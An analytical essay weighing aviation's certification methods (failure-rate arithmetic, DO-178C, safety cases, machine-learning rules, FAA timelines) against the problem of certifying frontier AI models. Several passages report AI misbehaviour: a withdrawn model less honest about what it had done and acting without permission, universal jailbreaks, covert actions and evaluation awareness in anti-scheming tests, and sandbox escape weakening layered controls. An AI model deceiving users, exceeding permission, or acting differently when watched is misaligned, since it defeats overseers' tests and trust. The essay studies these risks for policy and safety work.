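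If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(-rn). After n hours with no failures, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Since e^-3 is about 0.05, the highest rate the tester cannot rule out is about 3/n per hour.

To show that the failure rate is no higher than 10^-9 per hour, the tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running side by side would still need 340 years. If the software fails and the engineers fix it, they have a new program and the count starts again. ICAO's figures imply about 36 million scheduled flights in 2025. If these averaged two hours, the world's airlines would take about 40 years to fly three billion hours.

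Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that someone who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another n hours without failing.

Butler and Finelli also considered getting round the problem by having separate teams write their own versions of a program and multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because different people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

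### Why airliners are safe anyway

If neither tests nor calculations can establish such low failure rates, it is odd that airliners have achieved them. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, who studies risk and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that manufacturers got there by changing their designs slowly, flying them an enormous amount and learning from what went wrong. A new airliner has so much in common with its predecessors that their service experience, meaning their record in actual operation, is good evidence about it.

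Downer is pessimistic about applying aviation's methods to other dangerous technologies. Nuclear reactors are few, their designs vary, and learning about them through a long series of accidents would be unacceptable. Regulators who apply aviation's methods to reactors get similar paperwork without the history that makes it believable. Concorde poses a similar problem within aviation. Only 14 entered airline service, and they flew so little that one fatal crash, in 2000, gave the type a far worse record per flight than ordinary airliners.

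Some new designs, though, did well from the start. The Boeing 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, entered service in 1995 and had no fatal crash until 2013. It seems unlikely that the engineers were just lucky, so their methods must have given them some evidence of the plane's safety before it carried passengers.

In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo helped to explain how this could work. They start from the possibility that a carefully developed program has no dangerous faults at all. If the development process justifies 90 per cent confidence that it has none, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the software will never cause a catastrophe, however long the fleet flies. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require three billion hours of tests. Early service helps with the other 10 per cent, because faults that cause frequent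 failures would probably show up soon.

This is a good answer to the charge that DO-178C is only paperwork. But someone still has to justify the 90 per cent, and the best evidence for it is that earlier software developed in the same way has performed well for decades. So even the reply to Downer depends on service experience.

### What carries over to a frontier model

A frontier model is badly placed on both accounts, beginning with Downer's. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems telling the Wall Street Journal that the new model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when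 this might be unsafe. Users' experience with GPT-6 Astra would not have revealed either problem. Even if such experience were a better guide, developers would have little of it, because they replace their models so quickly.

The episode does show that tests can stop a bad model. One clear failure can be enough to hold a model back. Showing that a good model is safe is much harder, because no number of passed tests can prove it.

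The argument from careful development is no stronger, because testers already know that the models have dangerous faults. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had examined. Developers had made them harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. This progress does not justify concluding that a model probably has no dangerous faults.

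DO-178C would not help much either, because it relies on developers writing down what flight software must do and tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody has written a complete specification of what a general-purpose model should do, and nobody can identify the parameters responsible for a given answer. Regulators are working out how to certify machine learning on board aircraft, but they have started with narrow functions whose requirements engineers can still write down.

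The next step is to list the failure conditions. The FAA accepts complex software if engineers can predict how it might fail. Its example is a system that warns pilots of sudden changes in the wind ahead. The program may be very complex, but its failures amount to a false alert, misleading information or no warning. A frontier model writes code, advises on chemistry and operates other software. Its developer can list ways it might do harm, as Anthropic's framework does with its four risks, but can't claim that the list is complete. The British regulators' assumption of 100 failure conditions was rough, but engineers could check it against an actual aircraft.

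Aviation's calculation also leaves out deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of an external event includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, which airport security and locked cockpit doors deal with. An AI model's safeguards exist largely to stop people who are trying to misuse it. If one prompt in a billion defeats them, a tester who picks prompts at random will almost never find it, but an attacker who does can use it repeatedly and post it online. Because the failure rate depends on how hard people search for such prompts, it isn't a property of the model in the way that a pump's failure rate is a property of the pump.

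### Copies and layers

Copies of a model are like the three flight computers with the same bug. Because the copies have identical parameters, a prompt that defeats one is likely to defeat them all. A second copy will catch some of the first one's mistakes, but multiplying their error rates would underestimate how often both fail.

Developers combine different kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that include training the model to behave as intended, monitoring what it does, and running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. If three layers each independently missed one dangerous act in a hundred, only one in a million would get past all three.

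A more capable model may weaken several layers of protection at once. Monitoring works best when the model writes out its reasoning honestly, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. A model that is better at hacking is also better at getting out of a sandbox. OpenAI says the July break-in at Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Aircraft engineers would call this a common cause, and they would have to show that the layers were independent before counting the protection from all of them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is a sensible way to look for shared weaknesses but can't prove that there are none.

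### Models that can tell when they are in a test

A wing bends the same way on a test rig as it does in a storm, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, provides the best evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers gave models tasks in which they could act covertly, such as by hiding a relevant fact or breaking a rule. After training to prevent such actions, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also included more remarks that it was probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning to treat a test as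 more or less likely, the model took fewer covert actions in the first case than in the second. So some of the improvement probably came from the model recognizing the test, though nobody could say exactly how much.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in early tests, but the model said it was in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much from the results. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because better experiments would have taken too long.

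AI developers are in a stronger position than Butler and Finelli were in one respect, because they can run a million copies of a model at once, which would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. The number of hours is therefore no longer the main obstacle. The test still has to resemble real use, including the presence of attackers, and the model must be unable to tell the test from real use. Otherwise, more hours of testing only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

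The gap between o3's 0.4 per cent and the FAA's one in a billion does not show that AI is millions of times more dangerous. The FAA's figure is an average over ordinary flying and counts only failures that would kill people. The 0.4 per cent is the rate of covert actions in situations that researchers designed to elicit them, and most of those actions would do little or no damage.

Getting from one to the other requires knowing how often such situations arise in real use and how often a covert action leads to serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a million presents such a situation. The rate would be 0.004 × 10^-6, or four covert actions per billion tasks. At a billion tasks a day, that is four covert actions a day, but it would be 40,000 a day if the situation arose in one task in a hundred. Nobody has good figures for these inputs, and they vary with who is using the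 model and what they have connected it to.

### The argument for a safety case

Neither aviation's numbers nor its process rules carry over cleanly to frontier AI, so many researchers have turned to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics of detailed design rules complained that companies could follow them without thinking about whether the whole system was safe. A safety case requires the company to make that argument itself, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

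*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It sketches one for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the annual probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10^-7. By the same arithmetic as before, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million years of trouble-free use, so the safety case has to rely almost entirely on argument.

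In the sketch, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Experts choose abilities that a model would need to cause one, and tests show that this model lacks them. The developer adds a margin for a year of better prompts and tools and for some further training, and has to write a new safety case once that margin is used up. Of all the arguments a developer could make, this one is closest to an aircraft test, because an outsider can try to disprove its definite claim, provided that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

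As models become more capable, though, a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to do great harm. The developer can argue instead that its safeguards will hold, but that argument faces the problems of jailbreaks and shared weaknesses. Or it can argue that the model could do great harm but won't, in which case evaluation awareness undermines the main evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

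### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

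Its guidelines are fairly concrete. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- clean up training tasks so that they don't reward a model for cheating;
- keep the automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide that reasoning from monitors;
- track how often a model recognizes tests, and set a level at which this blocks further progress;
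- attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models to find the gaps;
- store records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This last measure may be more effective than it sounds, because it gives the people who most want the run to go ahead a reason to care about the safety case.

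The guidelines cover only training, not internal or public deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

By themselves, these guidelines look more like DO-178C than like a safety case. They list good practices, and Buhl and colleagues are clear that such a checklist doesn't amount to an argument that the risk is acceptable. DO-178C is also a list of good practices, and it has served aviation well, but it has decades of safe flying behind it. OpenAI's list is new, and the company expects to revise it. thezvi, a frequent commentator on AI, didn't know whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out. That seems fair, partly because so little is in place today.

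### What could go wrong with a safety case

A safety case has already failed badly in aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork and had missed the dangers because they assumed that the Nimrod, having flown for 30 years, was safe anyway.

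Nancy Leveson, whose experiment had cast doubt on independently written programs, thinks there is always a danger that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. An AI developer with a finished model and a competitor about to release another has an even stronger reason to be convinced by its own safety argument. OpenAI's vetoes help only a little, because the managers who hold them all work for OpenAI.

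There is also little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues concede, although most practitioners think they do. Such evidence is hard to get because the accidents are rare. Buhl and colleagues' main defence of safety cases is that when a developer has to write down each step of the argument, reviewers can see which step is weak. Today the weak step is often an unstated assumption, such as that a model below some score on a biology test can't help a terrorist.

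Regulators can still use risk thresholds if they ask for claims that somebody can check. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cited the FAA's one in a billion as an example, and thought such thresholds would be ideal for AI if anyone could estimate the risk reliably. Since nobody could, they recommended first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to set limits on what a model may be able to do without extra safeguards, and relying mainly on those limits to make decisions. They also warned that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Two years later, this order is still better, because a regulator can retest a claim about what a model can do, whereas a stated probability of 10^-7 mostly reflects what the developer believes.

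In December 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that they want to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the levels.

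## What would be certified when a model has no single purpose?

The FAA certifies an aircraft system for a purpose the manufacturer states, not as safe in general, and every later test refers to that statement. Under the rules described in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a system has to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. A weather radar, for example, has to detect storms, but the FAA doesn't assess how well it detects anything else.

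The approval also comes with operating limits. An airliner's approved flight manual gives its maximum weights, speeds and altitude, and the kinds of conditions it may fly in. US law forbids pilots to fly outside these limits.

Separate rules cover who may use the aircraft and how. Even after a manufacturer has proved that an autopilot can land safely in thick fog, an airline can't use it for such landings until the airline has its own authorisation, the pilots are trained and the runway has suitable equipment. The engineers who certify the autopilot therefore don't have to consider an untrained crew using it at a grass airstrip.

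### How aviation is fitting in machine learning

Machine learning is a good test of this method because aviation regulators have been trying for years to extend their rules to it. The FAA's roadmap starts by separating "learned" from "learning" systems. A learned system stops changing after training, so engineers can examine it before anybody flies with it. A learning system keeps adapting in service, so it soon differs from the version they examined. The FAA regards learning systems as a research topic and has deferred work on them.

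Even learned systems break the chain from requirements to code that DO-178C relies on. The FAA still expects its existing rules to be adequate for them, but it needs new ways for manufacturers to show compliance. It wants to gain experience with functions whose failure would do little harm before moving to more critical ones. In 2024 it thought agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on US research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

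EASA has gone further towards formal rules. Its 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 systems act with much more autonomy.

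The third effort is an industry standard that SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing together. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary flight software. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December.

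| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out or for later | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Learned systems in aircraft, beginning with low-risk functions | Systems that learn in service; ethics; AI for the efficient use of airspace | A plan, with methods agreed project by project and no date for general guidance |
| EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data | Reinforcement learning and generative AI | Consultation over; a second proposal was due in 2026 |
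| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Technical guidance, now extended to reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 | Binding requirements | Comments closed on 12 August |
| SAE International and EUROCAE standard | Systems trained on labelled examples and then fixed, up to Level C, in aircraft and air traffic control | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, security and human factors | Draft |

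Level C is for software whose failure would be "major" on the FAA's severity scale. If the hazard assessment rates the failure as more severe than that, the manufacturer can't use the standard.

NPA 2025-07 and the first issue of the industry standard both leave reinforcement learning for later. This caution is reasonable for aircraft, but it limits what AI regulators can borrow, because developers train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning. Aviation does not yet have a finished method for certifying the systems that people want an FAA for AI to certify.

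### Finding a runway with a camera

Narrow uses are much more promising. One example is a camera and a neural network that find the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. The numbers below are invented, but a manufacturer would have to work through the same steps.

The manufacturer begins with the function. Suppose the network marks the corners of the runway on the pilots' display. It can fail to find the runway, mark it in the wrong place or mark something else, such as a taxiway. If the pilots use the marks only to check the aircraft's other navigation equipment, engineers might rate a wrong mark as major, which keeps the network within Level C. If the autopilot followed the same network's marks to the ground with nothing to check them against, a wrong mark could kill everyone on board, and the draft standard would no longer apply.

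The developer next defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. Here it might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, a paved runway without snow, an approach at about three degrees, and distances from five kilometres down to 500 metres. Outside these conditions, the aircraft can still fly, but without the network. Choosing the right conditions is difficult, and EASA gives developers little help with it, according to the abstract of *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025).

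The domain determines the data. The team might divide it into four positions of the sun, three ranges of visibility, three runway surfaces, five distances and three sideways offsets:

4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 540 combinations

The team can now see which pictures are missing. If it has none of wet concrete in low sun, it can collect some or exclude those conditions from the domain. It also has to test the network at airports that were not in the training data, and count approaches instead of pictures, since hundreds of frames from one approach look almost the same.

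The amount of testing needed is also manageable. By the rule from the previous section, after 3,000 independent approaches without a wrong mark, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of wrong marks is below about one in 1,000. A few aircraft could fly that many approaches in a year or two.

One in 1,000 is not good enough for an airliner, so the last step is monitoring. A conventional program checks the time of day, the height and the quality of the picture. It also compares the marked runway with the aircraft's satellite position and a database of airports, and removes the mark if they disagree. If this check misses one wrong mark in 100, and its mistakes are independent of the network's, the pilots will see a wrong mark on about one approach in 100,000:

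10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5

The FAA wants research on monitors of this kind, including on how anyone can justify confidence in the backup.

Monitoring continues after the aircraft enters service. If the program keeps removing marks at one airport, engineers might find a new solar farm beside the runway. They can retrain the network on new pictures, but the FAA's roadmap calls for safety assurance of each new version.

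### A tool that only gives advice

The FAA also uses AI, because it runs American air traffic control. In June 2026 it gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth up to $876 million, partly for a traffic-planning tool named SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). SMART uses about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where too many flights will need the same airspace.

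SMART doesn't direct any aircraft. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, describes how specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, says "the machine never makes a decision", as quoted in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

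On 21 September, the FAA began a scheduled 90-day trial of SMART around Washington's three main airports. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that the controllers' union had taken no part in the system's design, testing or implementation. On 9 October, 25 Democratic members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the trial until it had answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. Four days later, 23 House Democrats requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. They worried that SMART might invent safety-critical information and questioned why the FAA was trying it first in such crowded airspace, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

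On 10 November, 50 days into the trial, the FAA announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of the centres that manage high-altitude traffic. The announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Three days later, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). But 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive evidence that anyone had properly validated the tool. They also cited reports of retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns (CNA, *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*). The FAA said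 it would answer the lawmakers directly.

The FAA has a fair argument that SMART is low-risk. Several people would have to miss a bad recommendation before it affected a flight, and a controller still watches the aircraft. But people who get good advice for months tend to stop checking it, which weakens this protection. The published results also don't show how well the review works. The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. Even if all 180 went smoothly, that is too few to rule out a serious problem in one reroute out of 60.

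The FAA could probably settle much of the dispute by publishing its test results. SMART has a specific purpose, so outsiders could ask how often its congestion predictions were correct, how often managers rejected its advice, and what those managers would do if it stopped working.

### The same steps for a general-purpose model

If a developer asked the FAA's engineers to treat a frontier model like the runway detector, the engineers would probably class it as learned, since its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. But a customer's instructions and tools can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

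The engineers would then ask for the model's intended function. The developer could answer that it responds to requests and carries out tasks on a computer, which is true but rules out almost nothing. Customers decide what the model is for, often after its release. One company may use it to summarise meetings while another uses it to advise patients about drug doses, and the developer may not know about either.

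Engineers can't rate the severity of a model's failures if the model has no definite function. A wrong number in a meeting summary is a nuisance, but in a drug dose it could kill somebody. In the runway example, the rating depended on whether the autopilot followed the mark, which the manufacturer controlled. The developer of a general-purpose model mostly doesn't control how its output is used.

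Aviation's severity scale doesn't fit frontier models either. Its classes describe what happens to an aircraft and the people on board, but a model's worst effects may fall on people who never used it, such as patients at a hospital that somebody attacked with its help.

Next, the engineers would look for an operational design domain. The model accepts any text in dozens of languages, and often pictures, files and web pages, so nobody can draw up a table of 540 combinations and look for the empty ones. The developer can sample real conversations to get a decent picture of ordinary use. But the sample covers only the customers the model has had so far, and a new product built on the model can suddenly change the mix of conversations.

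Monitoring is difficult for the same reason. The runway system switches off when it leaves its domain, and a pilot may fly only in the conditions that the approval covers. A general-purpose model has no such domain, so developers list forbidden uses and train filters to catch them, and customers may generally do anything the developer hasn't thought to forbid.

Deliberate misuse raises a deeper problem because making a model more competent makes the misuse more harmful. In an accident, the product does something its designer didn't want, and a better product would do it less often. But when a criminal asks a model to write software that breaks into a company's network and the software works, the model has functioned correctly. The developer can train the model to refuse, but a security team has good reasons to request the same software to test its own defences, and the model can't reliably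 tell who is asking.

Aviation relies on airport security to prevent most misuse, but after the September 11 attacks the FAA also required stronger cockpit doors. A stronger door works against nearly every hijacker because they all have to get through it. AI developers have nothing as simple to put between a model and the people who would misuse it, and users can remove any safeguards from an open-weight model.

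### Certifying against a short list of catastrophes

A regulator could name a few disasters that no model may help to cause, as Anthropic does with its four risks, and require tests for those alone. It wouldn't need to know everything a model is for, and customers would judge how useful the model is for poetry or accounting.

This makes the evaluator's job much smaller. An evaluator can't test whether a model is safe for general use, but can test whether it helps untrained people carry out the difficult steps towards a known biological weapon. The list also deals with misuse directly, because the evaluator assumes a malicious user. And it concentrates on harms too large for lawsuits and refunds to put right.

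But a certificate against named catastrophes keeps the part of aviation's test that is hardest for AI. The FAA is exploring a way to approve unusual systems by asking, roughly, whether engineers have described the right behaviour (intent), whether the system delivers it (correctness), and whether anything else the system does could cause unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The certificate drops the first two questions and keeps a version of the third, which is manageable because it covers only harms that somebody has already listed.

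Certification would therefore miss a new kind of disaster until somebody added it to the list. It would also miss harms that are individually small. If a model gives slightly wrong medical advice to a hundred million people, the total harm could exceed that of many disasters, but no test for biological weapons would reveal it. A regulator can accept these gaps if the certificate states plainly what it covers. But a company may advertise its model as government-certified, and customers may take that to mean that it gives good advice.

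### Regulating each use

The other reply is to regulate what people do with the model rather than the model itself. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They point out that federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector where companies might use AI. A new agency would take years to staff, while the existing ones could start sooner. They also think it is easier to teach an aviation expert about AI than an AI expert about every industry that uses it.

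In their case study of aviation, they found that the FAA's legal powers generally cover AI in both air traffic control and onboard aircraft systems. The gaps were in how the FAA uses those powers, including software assurance, testing, pilot licensing and cybersecurity. They warn that agencies everywhere will struggle without more staff who understand AI and better ways to test it.

For ordinary products, certifying the product works better than certifying the model, because the product has an intended function. A regulator can't say how accurate a general-purpose model should be, but it can set an accuracy standard for a tool that reads chest X-rays and require its maker to prove the tool meets it, whichever model is inside.

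The FAA's rollout of SMART shows that legal authority and expertise don't guarantee caution. The FAA had both, and people could reject the narrow tool's advice, but the agency still deployed it nationally before the planned trial period was over. The FAA also writes the safety rules, uses the tool, pays for it and, according to a Politico report described by AVweb, is negotiating for the right to buy shares in the company that makes it. A regulator outside the FAA would not have those interests, though it would know less about air traffic.

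Misuse exposes a more basic weakness in regulating each use. A terrorist group doesn't belong to a regulated sector and won't apply for approval. An agency usually learns of the use only after the harm has happened, and the developer is the only company that could have prevented it. Corrigan and colleagues concede that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency, and they don't rule out new powers for general-purpose AI. They also note that most major frameworks proposed at the time combined central oversight with existing agencies.

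Regulating each product separately also leaves a gap when products share a flawed model. If a hospital, a bank and an airline all buy products built on the same model, each one's regulator sees a single product. Perhaps none of the regulators could notice that the same fault is causing trouble in all three, or make the developer fix it.

Aviation already divides responsibility for shared parts. An engine has its own type certificate, and its maker publishes the limits within which it will work. The aircraft manufacturer must show that its installation respects those limits. Responsibility for a model could be split in a similar way, with one body testing it for catastrophic abilities and sector regulators checking the products built on it. The EU already does something like this. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, while EASA writes the rules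 for AI in aircraft.

The comparison with engines works only if the developer can state limits that a product maker can rely on. The maker of a medical tool would need to know how often and in which languages the model gets medical questions wrong, and whether an update has changed this. Even then, the arrangement would not cover the most popular use of frontier models, the chatbots that developers sell directly to the public. In that case no product maker narrows the model to one job, and no sector regulator has a finished product to check.

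## Can certification keep up with models released every few months?

Even a regulator that knew exactly what to certify would have to finish before the developer replaced the model. The FAA says a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years to certify, and a changed version of an existing type typically takes three to five. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.2 on 11 December. These releases were 97 and 29 days apart.

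### Thirteen years and counting

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA approved the first versions in March 2017. Two other versions took much longer. The FAA approved the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026 after "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). The largest, the MAX 10, followed on 20 October, about nine years after Boeing introduced it at the Paris air show, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

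The 777-9, a larger version of the 777, has taken longer still to certify. Boeing applied on 6 December 2013, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Other notices give the date as May 2015 or August 2022, probably because an application for an airliner lapses after five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. Subpart B*. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Singapore Airlines’ new planes and seats delayed again due to certification issues* reported that, according to the airline, the new seats for its 777-9s had been certified but the aircraft had not. Later that month, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described the certification as heading for another delay.

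Air taxis are a better comparison for a new technology. Most are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. At a House hearing in December 2025, the chairman of the aviation subcommittee, Troy Nehls, complained that "no one has a type certificated (TC) aircraft yet". This was still true a year later, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Uber's air taxi division had expected to start services in 2023. Joby Aviation bought the division and aimed for 2024. By November 2026, both Joby and its rival Archer had moved their first passenger operations to 2027, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026).

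These figures overstate how long a finished aircraft waits for the FAA, because manufacturers apply early and keep designing, building and fixing the aircraft during certification. But the figures still show that a developer could not simply submit a model to an FAA-style agency and receive a certificate before releasing its next one.

### Where the years go

Most of the rules that a new version of an airliner must meet, known as its certification basis, already exist. The FAA adds rules for a few unusual features, as it did in the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* for the 777X's folding wingtips. An air taxi that rises like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane has no ready-made list of rules, so the FAA has to assemble one.

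Next, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on the means of compliance, the methods for proving that the aircraft meets each rule. The FAA did not accept the means of compliance for Archer, founded in 2018, until January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive*. By then, Joby was in the fourth of five stages and preparing for flights in which FAA pilots would evaluate its aircraft.

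The FAA handles many of the difficult questions through issue papers. Each sets out a question about the design, such as which standard should apply to a new kind of battery, and records how the FAA and the company resolve it. Air taxi manufacturers said at the December hearing that they often couldn't identify the standards they had to meet, and that the process was not transparent.

Showing compliance is the last and longest stage of certification. EASA's *Aircraft certification* gives the period as five years for a large aircraft, which can be extended if necessary. Little of this time is spent flying. By mid-July 2026, the 737 MAX 10 had flown about 2,060 hours over 972 test flights, equivalent to about 86 days of continuous flying by one aircraft (Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026)). When the flight tests ended later that month, the system safety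 assessments, which examine how the aircraft could fail and how badly, were 32 per cent complete (Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026)).

Some of the delay was useful. Boeing discovered that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions, and the FAA required a redesign because the heat might weaken the structure around the engine inlet. If the FAA had approved the MAX 7 two years earlier, it might have done so without finding the fault.

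Other delays come from working out the rules during the project, and Congress is trying to reduce them. The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act (S. 3885), introduced in February 2026, would make the FAA specify when an air taxi manufacturer needs an issue paper and publish expected times for each milestone and guidance on what it will delegate. According to Mondaq, a Senate committee passed an amended version on 22 July, with three recorded votes against, and sent it to the full Senate, while the House version was still in committee. The FAA also plans to revise its airliner standards so that fewer projects need exemptions and special conditions, as Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports.

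Both measures would mostly let officials settle questions once for everyone instead of project by project, though neither sets a deadline by which the FAA must approve an aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise agree with developers on tests and passing scores before anyone submitted a model, and the review would then consist mainly of running the tests.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*).

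Five years is about 261 weeks, so the shortest normal certification of a new aircraft would last through 37 such leads:

261 ÷ 7 ≈ 37

A nine-year certification would last through 67. A regulator that worked at this speed would be examining models that nobody had used for years.

The American AI Security Act's review period of 30 days, which can be extended to 60, is much closer to the pace of releases. Thirty days is about 60 per cent of the median lead, and 60 days is longer than the median lead. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.1 on the day it was otherwise ready for release, a 30-day review would have ended on 12 December, one day after GPT-5.2 came out.

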